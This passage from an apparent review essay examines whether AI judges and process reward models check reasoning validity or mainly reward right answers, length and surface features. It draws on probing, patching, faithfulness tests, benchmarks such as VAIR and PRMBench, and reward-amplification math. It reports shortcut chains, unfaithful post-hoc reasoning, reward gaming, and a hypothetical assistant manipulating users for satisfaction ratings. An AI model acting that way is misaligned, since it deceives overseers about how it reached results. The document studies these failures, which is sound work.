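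They interpret the 89% as a sign that the model can represent validity, but the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead, since the two match whenever the model judges correctly. A probe that predicts the verdict would fail on exactly the solutions that fool the model, as this one did. A second probe, which was also trained on solutions that fool the model, stayed near chance on them. This is better evidence than the first probe's failure that the activations had no easily readable information about the validity of those solutions, though a more complex probe might have found some.

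A successful probe also wouldn't show that the judge uses the information. The activations might record that a step is invalid while the verdict depends on the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. Sun and colleagues took invalid solutions that had fooled four open models and added 1 to each final answer. They recorded the activations at the altered answer and patched them into the run on the original solution. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Patching a single layer flipped it in 14% to 47% of cases.

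This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but not that the models ignore the steps. Adding 1 to the answer also breaks the last step, because 39 ÷ 3 isn't 14, so a judge that checked only that step would change its verdict too. Showing that a judge uses validity would require the converse experiment, in which two solutions share an answer but differ in one inference. Patching the activations at that inference should change the verdict, and patching unrelated activations, as a control, should have no effect.

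*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with other interventions. Removing the relevant activations should destroy the behavior, and the effect should carry over to new examples. It also warns that patching can create internal states that don't normally occur in the network and can change several correlated variables at once.

Both warnings apply to work on whether models internally represent their own mistakes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. For one small model, the probe gave a chain with a wrong answer a higher error score than one with a right answer 95% of the time. Most attempts to use this signal to improve the reasoning had little effect or made it worse. Using the probe's score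 to choose the best of 12 chains gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote over the answers. Blending in activations from a correct chain reduced accuracy from 65% to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their results fit that description only loosely. A patch that wrecks the model's output may have failed because the activations didn't belong together, which tells us little about what the signal normally does. In a larger model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 15 problems. The probe also predicted wrong answers rather than invalid steps. Still, the work shows that a probe can be very accurate without giving researchers a way to control the reasoning.

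Even a successful intervention may not isolate validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, that could control almost completely whether it called an argument valid. Other directions had the same effect on whether it called a statement true. The activations for "valid" and "invalid" differed in much the same way as those for "true" and "false", which suggests that the model partly represents validity and plausibility together, much like belief bias in people. A researcher who found only the validity directions might wrongly conclude that the model represented validity separately from plausibility.

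### Whether the answer depends on the chain

The policy needs different tests, because it could write valid steps that have no effect on its answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates three kinds of faithfulness. Logical faithfulness means the written premises entail the answer, which is close to validity. Causal faithfulness means the written steps influenced the model's computation. Temporal faithfulness means the model stops writing once its answer is settled.

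The simplest causal test is to change a step, such as the 39 in solution A, and see whether the answer changes with it. If it doesn't, the policy may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the mistake, which would be a sign of good reasoning.

Truncation avoids this ambiguity. Researchers cut the chain after each step, make the model answer immediately, and record the step after which the answer no longer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Depending on the dataset, this sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for GPT-oss-20B.

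They then corrupted numbers in GPT-oss-20B's chains for competition problems. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier steps clearly affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues call the later ones "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on it. But changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases, so the model could still respond to them. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact earlier steps when the later ones were corrupted, but when they corrupted the earlier steps, they removed everything that followed, so the model had no chance to recover. They also studied only chains that had considerably raised the model's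 confidence in its answer, which leaves out problems it could solve without a chain.

A model depends on its chain more for some questions than for others. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its chain: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three improved more gradually.

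They measured the mismatch by how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so considerable mismatch remained even on hard questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise found that nine open models often settled on an answer before or after their text first gave it. In the most common case, they kept writing after they had settled.

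Even when researchers can read a model's answer from its activations before the chain of thought begins, the model may not use that early representation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this by finding a direction that predicted the answer before the chain began and then pushing the activations along it. These pushes changed the final answer far more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the early representation did influence the outcome on those tasks.

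Early commitment to an answer can also help expose shortcuts. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems in which the question's index number was secretly the answer. They counted a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if the model answered correctly with this hint but incorrectly without it. After each step, they forced an answer and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next words. For one model, this early confidence was higher for a shortcut chain than for an honest one about 87% of the time. In a coding task with an openly stated hint, the figure was only 64%, where 50% is chance.

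None of these tests measures validity. A model may know at once that 39 ÷ 3 is 13 and still write a valid explanation, and a model that commits to its answer late may have reached it through an invalid step. Early commitment is suspicious mainly when the question is too hard for the model to answer without a chain of reasoning.

A test can also show that a chain of reasoning helps without showing that the reasoning itself does, because the extra text might help only by giving the model more computation. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, controlled for this in image generators that write a plan before they draw. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's own plan raised the image's score by 0.40, while filler of the same length lowered it by 0.05. The content mattered, but a single descriptive sentence from an unrelated model helped about as much as the full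 plan. Xu and colleagues note that such substitutions measure how much the text helps the image generator, not whether writing it took reasoning. The same control would be useful for chains of reasoning, though results from images may not carry over.

### What would count against validity

If a judge learned validity, its accuracy should not drop much when both chains reach the right answer, or when length or tone favors the invalid chain. An edit that breaks an inference should lower its score more than a harmless edit of the same size, and equally valid chains should get nearly equal scores. If any of these predictions fails by a wide margin on solutions that people can judge reliably, the judge relies at least partly on something other than validity. This conclusion would hold even if a probe found validity in the judge's activations. It would also hold if the judge were a generative reward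 model that gave well-written reasons, since those may not be what produced the verdict.

If a policy writes invalid steps but still gets the right answer, that is evidence against the claim that it learned to write valid reasoning. Changing the steps to see whether the answer changes tests faithfulness instead, and an unchanged answer is evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

A model could pass all these tests and still be using another shortcut, because any rule that agrees with validity on every test pair gets the same score. For example, a judge might only check whether a solution mentions every number in the problem. In the pencil problem, these are 4, 12, 9 and 3. Solution A mentions all of them, while B leaves out 9 and C leaves out 12 and 3. The judge would choose A over both, however long or confident they were, and even though C has the right answer. Tests for length, tone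 and the final answer would therefore not detect this shortcut.

Changing 39 to 36 would expose that judge, because its score would stay the same. A judge that also recomputed the arithmetic would pass this test but still accept "12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 + 9 = 13". That solution mentions all four numbers, calculates correctly and gets the right answer, but its steps have nothing to do with Maya's pencils. Each new test eliminates some of the rules a judge could be using but leaves others.

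Making a test larger helps only with the kinds of pairs it contains. If a judge makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen pairs, its error rate on pairs of that kind is probably below 1%, but it could still be high on kinds of invalid reasoning that the test left out. Varied tests are therefore more useful than large ones, especially when their writers have not seen the training data and are trying to find an invalid argument that the judge will accept.

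## Whether trained judges catch bad reasoning behind right answers

Sun and colleagues asked nine reasoning models and 195 people to grade mathematical solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The models could solve nearly all the problems, but several gave full marks to about half or more of the bad solutions. The study is good evidence that a right answer makes a model less likely to reject the steps before it. It is weaker evidence that models can't recognize invalid steps, because many of the solutions are incomplete or badly ordered rather than strictly invalid.

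### Four ways to damage a solution

The dataset contains 1,001 solutions and is called VAIR, short for "Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning". Sun and colleagues built it from grade-school and competition problems and checked every solution by hand. This is what the four kinds of damage would do to solution A of the pencil problem:

| Damage | Solutions in VAIR | The same damage to solution A |
|---|---|---|
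| Missing premise | 258 | The problem no longer mentions the brother, but the solution still subtracts 9. |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | "That makes 39 ÷ 3 = 13 each. After giving away 9, Maya has 48 − 9 = 39 left. Four boxes of 12 hold 48 pencils." |
| Missing step | 228 | "Four boxes of 12 hold 48 pencils. Divided among 3 friends, that makes 39 ÷ 3 = 13 each." |
| Circular argument | 256 | "Each friend must get 13, because 13 is the only share consistent with an equal division of Maya's pencils." |

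Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, where 3 meant they found no flaw. A grade counted as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got anything less. Graders also scored two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with right answers and sound reasoning and the other with wrong answers and flawed reasoning. A grader that looked only at the final answer would be right on almost every control and wrong on almost all of VAIR.

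Each of the 195 people solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Sun and colleagues also tested three process reward models and Jev, a model that scores a whole solution at once. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Graders | Solving | Right answer, sound reasoning | Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | Right answer, bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 94.7 or more | 90.5 to 96.6 | 97.4 to 99.9 | 25.2 to 83.4 |
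| 195 people | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Process reward models and Jev | not tested | 79.3 to 89.8 | 69.5 to 93.8 | 41.6 to 67.8 |

OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on the bad solutions, at 25.2%. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Newer models generally did better, and the best two were especially good at catching missing premises and shuffled steps.

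Sun and colleagues conclude that people grade bad reasoning almost as well as they solve problems, while models grade it much worse. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. People graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People were also stricter overall, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10% for every model. The average of the scores on sound solutions and on bad solutions with right answers is 79% for people, between 71% and 74% for GPT 5, and between 87% and 90% for Claude Fable 5.

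### Whether the right answer is to blame

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to an answer confirmation bias, in which a model judges a solution's steps more leniently when it has reached the same answer itself. This resembles belief bias in people.

The scores alone don't establish this, because the wrong-answer controls differ from VAIR in more than the final answer. The flaws in the controls are mostly false statements, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculation, while a solution with shuffled or missing steps contains only true statements. A judge that checked for false statements, without considering the final answer separately, would also do well on the controls and badly on much of VAIR.

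The graders' written reasoning provides some evidence of the bias. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, labeled the reasoning by whether the grader first solved the problem itself and how it treated the flaw. Graders often solved the problem first, then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. They rarely explained flaws away when the answer was wrong. The labels are rough, since they agreed with a human's only about three quarters of the time, and for closed models the labeler saw only a summary of the reasoning.

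One published case is also less clear than Sun and colleagues suggest. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gives the right answer, 20 trucks, but surrounds it with invented principles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, with the explanation that the solution contained the reasoning behind *t* + 2*t* = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the solution never states this equation. But it does describe 20 as the number that makes 60 when added to twice as many cars, so Astra's generous reading had some basis.

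The patching experiment provides more direct evidence. Swapping in activations from a wrong answer changed between 40% and 67% of verdicts, depending on the type of damage to the reasoning, but the differences between types were not significant. The answer therefore influences the verdict whatever is wrong with the reasoning.

In this breakdown, a third to three fifths of the verdicts stayed the same without a right answer, so Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they call a right answer causally necessary for the failures. A changed verdict also doesn't mean that the grader detected the original flaw. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted an empty explanation of an algebraic simplification. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient should have been 21 instead of 22, but it still did not flag the explanation. A wrong answer gives a grader an easy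 reason to reject a solution, and without that reason the grader may accept bad steps that it would not have checked closely in either case.

Probes of the graders' activations provide a little more evidence. While a grader reasoned about a flawed solution that it would go on to accept, the probe's estimate of the probability that the solution was valid rose from about 50% to over 80%. Sun and colleagues think the right answer gradually overrode the model's internal signal of the flaw. But this probe, like the earlier one with 89% accuracy, may have learned to predict the verdict, so the rise may only show the grader reaching its verdict.

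A second set of probes, trained on all the solutions, classified 84% to 93% of the solutions with shuffled steps as invalid, while the three models themselves judged only 17% to 50% of them invalid. The models apparently had information about the order of the steps that they didn't use in their verdicts. The probes might instead have detected a surface sign of shuffling, such as a solution that ends in the middle of a calculation.

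### False steps and natural mistakes

Two other studies used errors that are less open to dispute. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, edited 720 correct solutions to examination and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone. Another changed only the final answer, and a third put the same wrong answer everywhere the right one had appeared. Three language models then judged each version, with these acceptance rates in percent:

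| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the chain made no measurable difference. But these chains are long, and the later steps continue as if the number were unchanged, so a tolerant judge might treat the change as a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered to the steps after it.

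The last two rows avoid that problem. Putting the wrong answer throughout the chain damages more of the reasoning than changing it once at the end, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more of the solutions with the wrong answer throughout. This suggests that they give credit when a chain agrees with its answer. They still rejected many of these solutions, so agreement isn't all they check. R1-distill, a smaller model, accepted most wrong answers of either kind.

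In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that models made on their own. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to very hard physics questions, and physicists and language models marked the first false step in any solution that had one. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about one in six) contained an error.

Eight models, including one of the three that wrote the solutions, looked for errors in them, first without the answer and then with an answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. Knowing the answer raised their average accuracy from 64% to 80%, with errors and clean solutions weighted equally. Nearly all the gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, detection fell 8 points, with a margin of error from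 −20 to +3. A developer who gave a judge the answer key and looked only at overall accuracy would think the judge had become better at checking reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false answers. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the judges flagged the solution 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When given a wrong answer as the correct one, the judges flagged clean solutions 58 points more often. In 83% of these new flags, the judge placed the error in the middle of the reasoning, in effect finding fault with a sound step to explain why the conclusion didn't match the answer it was given.

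The main weakness is that only 24 solutions had a right answer and a real error, and the lead author had to settle the label on 16 of them. But the false answers changed verdicts on identical text in all seven judges, which is stronger evidence that the answer affects verdicts than the difference between VAIR and its controls.

### How much a reader may fill in

People also did badly on one part of VAIR, catching only about half of the missing steps. Sun and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but it is a little better, since people marked down only 17% of the sound solutions. The low catch rate suggests that many of them didn't consider a skipped step a flaw.

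In one of these solutions, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 and again 15 miles before the end. The solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops, leaving out the step that subtracts 15. DeepSeek R1 flagged the omission as minor and gave the solution full marks, as a teacher reasonably might.

The grading instructions can be read as allowing a missing step. They call for strict attention to validity and list logical leaps among the reasons for a grade of 1, but they define a 3 as an accurate and complete answer to every part of the question. They include an example with shuffled steps, which gets a 1, but no example with a missing step. Passing a solution with a missing step is therefore easier to reconcile with the instructions than passing a shuffled one, which contradicts the example.

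Under the strict definition of validity, the lenient grader is right. Henry did ride 25 miles, and this follows from the problem whether or not the solution shows the subtraction. Leaving out the step makes the reasoning harder to check, but it doesn't make the conclusion invalid. Shuffled steps also still follow from the problem, whatever their order. A missing premise is different, because nothing in the altered pencil problem would justify subtracting 9. Three open models caught between 63% and 73% of missing premises, the part of VAIR that most clearly tests validity. They did much better here than on shuffled or missing steps, but still missed at least a quarter of the flaws.

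Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found the same tolerance in four models with up to 26 billion parameters. When asked whether the answer followed, the models passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a required step removed. Madiraju calls this defensible where a reader can infer the step. The largest model caught invented facts more often than missing steps, rejecting 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step.

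Vague instructions can't fully explain the tolerance, however. In their work on activations, Sun and colleagues told open models more bluntly that they must reject any solution with logical gaps, even if its answer was right. The three models whose results were broken down by type of damage still caught only 14% to 41% of missing steps.

Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that this causes the bias, but they didn't train any models to find out. They tested the kind of model from which a developer might build a generative reward model, so their results don't show what such a model would learn from human comparisons of reasoning. They also didn't test a verifier trained on proofs that experts had scored.

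### Why process reward models overcredit wrong steps

Process reward models are closer to what a developer would want in a judge because they train on labels for individual steps, but they caught at most about two thirds of the bad solutions in VAIR. These models and Jev each caught 74% to 91% of circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of missing steps. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 67.8% overall and wrongly rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. When it missed a flaw, its lowest step score so far stayed above 0.8 on average throughout the solution, as it did for sound reasoning.

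*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency overcrediting. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical steps with known errors, the same Qwen model accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of right ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 79% of wrong steps and ThinkPRM-7B accepted 49%. GenPRM-7B was an exception, accepting only 26% of wrong steps, but it also rejected 48% of right ones.

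One cause is that most step labels are positive. In PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A solution with one mistake fails as a whole but usually has several good steps before the mistake.

Process reward models usually learn from such labels with a pointwise loss, which treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. If *s* is the model's probability that a step is correct, the loss is −ln *s* for a correct step and −ln(1 − *s*) for a wrong one. When a step looks equally typical of right and wrong steps, the model minimizes its average loss by scoring it 0.73, the base rate of correct steps in the training data. This base rate makes the model lenient, since a step scores below 0.5 only if it looks more than 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of right ones.

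The base rate accounts for some wrong acceptances but can't be the whole problem. A higher base rate raises every score but doesn't change their order, so a developer could undo its effect by raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.73. If a plausible wrong step still scores higher than a right one, the model has failed to tell them apart. The Qwen model also learned largely from automatic labels, so the balance of labels in PRM800K can't directly explain its errors.

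Automatic step labels depend on the final answer again. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a 2026 paper on errors in such labels, shows how this credits a wrong step if the model later corrects itself. For example, after solution B divides 48 by 3, a strong model might notice that the solution forgot the 9 pencils and go on to reach 13, so the wrong division would get a good label. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens most with missing or shuffled steps, which a strong model can easily repair.

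Some wrong steps may also be harder for a judge to catch than others. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the language model o4-mini judged altered steps. The ones it wrongly accepted more often contained procedural words such as "substitute" and "cancel", and it tended to describe them as a natural next step. It was better at catching altered steps that contained fractions, roots or sums. Checking a calculation is apparently easier for it than checking whether one step leads to the next.

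### A correction that also rejects more good steps

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training method that replaces the pointwise loss with the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to a right and a wrong step that follow the same earlier steps. Because this loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the model can't lower it by scoring everything highly. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong next steps. For example, after "Four boxes of 12 hold 48 pencils", the right next step subtracts 9, and the wrong one is 39 ÷ 3 = 13, which is true but comes too early. Skipping a step like this is almost exactly the missing-step damage in VAIR, so PRISM might help there, but they didn't test it on that dataset.

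Training starts with pairs that the model already separates well and moves on to closer ones. It leaves out pairs in which the wrong step scores higher at the outset, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably. Those are also the clearest cases of overcrediting. On PRMBench, the results in percent were:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 69.3 | 4.3 |
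| Pointwise loss with the added pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 |

The second row shows that the extra data made little difference under the old loss. PRISM accepts far fewer wrong steps, but it still accepts nearly half of them, and it rejects three times as many right steps. Judging by the published precision, PRMBench has about six right steps for each wrong one, so PRISM accepts about 2,900 fewer wrong steps but rejects about 6,800 more right ones.

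Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade, because accepting bad reasoning does more harm. Suppose a developer generates many solutions and picks one that the judge accepts. If a share *p* of solutions are good, and the judge accepts a share α of the bad ones and rejects a share β of the good ones, the chance that the chosen solution is good approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

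If α is zero, the formula gives 1 whatever β is, as long as the judge accepts some good solutions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong rejections only slow the search down, but this holds only if the judge never accepts a bad solution. If 30% of solutions are good, and step error rates are used in place of error rates on whole solutions, the formula gives 37% for the original model and 44% for PRISM. It would give 47% if PRISM had kept the original model's low rate of wrong rejections. PRISM still does better than the original model in this example, but its extra wrong rejections lower its result by three points, which a longer search would not recover.

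Other tests were less favorable. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a judge that marks every solution correct scores zero. PRISM raised F1 from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and lowered it slightly on the three harder sets. On olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 58.5% on flawed solutions but fell from 85.5% to 72.6% on correct ones. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a small policy with PRISM as the judge, the policy's final answers improved on three of six benchmarks, including an 11-point gain on grade-school problems, and became slightly worse on two.

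### Science and logic

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and physics, where errors are relatively easy to define. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from VAIR's, is a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three people annotated each solution. The benchmark uses the same task and F1 score as ProcessBench, and it includes solutions with wrong answers as well as right ones.

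| Judge | F1 in mathematics | Average F1 in science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| 13 process reward models, range | 34.8 to 78.3 | 9.3 to 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| VersaPRM, trained on other subjects too | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted to find errors | 83.4 | 63.8 |

Part of the drop may come from length. The new solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, which makes the first error harder to locate. Training on mathematics seems to matter too, since VersaPRM did better outside mathematics than several models that beat it on ProcessBench.

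The process reward models score low mostly because they accept wrong steps. In biology, the strongest one approved 94% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 20% of the flawed ones. Across all subjects, the four best process reward models overlooked the first wrong step in 53% of flawed solutions, compared with 27% for the four best general language models. The language models more often objected too early, to a sound step.

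## What a model learns when it is trained to satisfy the judge

A judge that misses half of all wrong steps can still help someone choose between two finished solutions. Its mistakes matter more when a policy is trained to satisfy it, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. Rewards for better reasoning improved models in several experiments, but in others they made no difference, lowered accuracy or produced more convincing mistakes.

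### How a small bias in the judge grows

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each solution by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the judge's score and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. For two solutions to the same problem, this means

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

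The judge in the earlier linear example gives validity a weight of 0.62 and length a weight of 0.22. If two solutions are equally valid but one is longer by one unit, the longer one scores 0.22 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators with that preference would choose the longer solution 55% of the time. But if the reference model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the longer one 90% of the time. DPO is designed to find the same policy, so it amplifies the bias just as much.

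A rare flaw can grow even faster. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's solutions contains a phrase that raises the judge's score by 3 points without making the solution better. The table shows what the best policy would do in both examples.

| β | Longer of two equally valid solutions | Solutions with the overrated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 29% |
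| 0.3 | 68% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 90% | nearly 100% |

A developer who tested the judge on 1,000 of the reference model's solutions would expect to see the phrase in only one, and could easily miss the problem.

Training amplifies the judge's correct preferences by the same formula, so a bias toward length may not do much harm at first. But once every step of a solution follows, validity can't increase, and the policy can raise its score further only through length or some other spurious feature. Padding can also offset the score lost to a mistake. Under this judge, three extra units of length add 0.66 to the score, slightly more than one unit of validity does, and adding filler is usually easier than repairing an argument.

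In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyzes what happens when two options tie for the highest reward, as solutions A and C do when only the answer counts. Xu adds a tiny amount ε to the value of one option, then derives a reward function that would produce the new values. This function differs from the original by less than 2ε everywhere, yet the best policy now always chooses the favored option. The highest achievable reward barely changes, so a developer who watched only the reward might not notice that the policy had switched from valid to invalid reasoning.

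Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, removes the jump but lowers the reward somewhat. The penalty for leaving the reference model has a similar effect. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.001 between two scores changes the odds by only 1%. The theorem describes exactly optimal policies, which real training does not reach. The change could also be for the better, because a small extra reward for valid steps could break the tie between A and C in A's favor.

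### Favorable evidence from grade-school problems

In an encouraging early experiment, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems and varied what the training rewarded. In each round, the model wrote many solutions, a selection rule picked some of them, and the model learned to imitate those. One rule selected solutions with right answers. Another selected whichever of 96 solutions an outcome-trained reward model scored highest. That reward model had learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. A third rule used a process reward model to select the best of 96 candidates for each step.

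The process reward model learned from 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions, not from pairwise comparisons. People also checked 200 solutions from each method in the table below, all of which had reached the right answer. The ranges again reflect disagreement between raters. In every row, a reward model chose the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Starting point | Reward in further training | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Wrong answers |
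|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | Right final answer | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| A few examples in the prompt | Outcome-trained reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Right final answer | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
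| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasize the differences among 12.4% for training directly on final answers, 5.5% with the outcome-trained reward model and 3.8% with process feedback. But only the policy with the 3.8% figure had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. Among policies that started that way, the reward made no clear difference, and training on final answers did as well as process feedback. The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% is a fairer comparison of rewards, though the ranges overlap.

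Choosing the final solution with a reward model instead of a majority vote also reduced flawed reasoning, from 11.4% to 4.4% for the policy that only imitated human solutions.

The most surprising result is that the outcome-trained reward model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). The pattern was similar at the final step, where the whole solution was available, so the difference doesn't come only from early steps, where later mistakes can't be predicted. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, validity was the easier feature to learn here, the reverse of what happens when a network relies on a shortcut.

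They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A wrong step in a mathematics problem rarely leads to the right answer, but in other tasks bad behavior may help produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

The training also applied fairly little optimization pressure. A flaw that appears in one solution in 1,000 would turn up in only about 9% of batches of 96 solutions, which limits how quickly the policy could learn to exploit it. For the policies that started from a few examples, the researchers also retrained the reward model on new solutions after each round, so the reward model had a chance to correct its mistakes about the kinds of solutions the policy had begun to write.

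### Rewarding better reasoning among right answers

More recent projects keep the reward for a correct answer and add a smaller reward for how the policy reached it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* does this with pairwise labels from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge compared reasoning chains with correct answers on four criteria, which cover the soundness and efficiency of both the individual steps and the overall argument. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of order, and kept only consistent verdicts without ties. They then trained a reward model on about 103,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

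If *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is this model's score for the chain, the policy's reward is

$$r = v\,\big(0.8 + 0.2\,\sigma(t)\big)$$

Wrong answers therefore get a reward of 0, and right answers get between 0.8 and 1. If solution A has a chain score of 2 and solution C a score of −2, their rewards are 0.98 and 0.82. This formula narrows the set of optimal policies, although the paper states that it preserves the set. A and C would get the same reward if only the answer counted, but the formula gives A more because the judge prefers its chain.

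The judge's influence can also be larger than its weight of 0.2 suggests. The policy trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from each solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In a group made up only of A and C, this turns rewards of 0.98 and 0.82 into 1 and −1, the same values that a right and a wrong answer would get. On problems that the policy always solves, the training signal comes entirely from the judge's preference.

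Across three policies, adding the reward raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points over training on right answers alone. This gain is good evidence that the reward taught something useful, because the reward model was never trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning became more valid. The paper reports that the trained policies reason better, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was again the judge for that comparison, so the result mainly shows that training satisfied the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which checks for wrong steps, agreed with the AI judge's preferences on only 46.3% of held-out pairs. The paper attributes this to the model's limited ability to assess the organization of long chains. The AI judge may also have decided most of the comparisons on efficiency and organization.

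Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, study problems whose answers the policy has already memorized. The policy can earn the full reward on these problems by recalling the answer and writing a justification for it. To create this situation, they first trained models mostly on bare answers to mathematics and medical questions, then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions. On the medical questions, ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the reasoning behind right answers, according to an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

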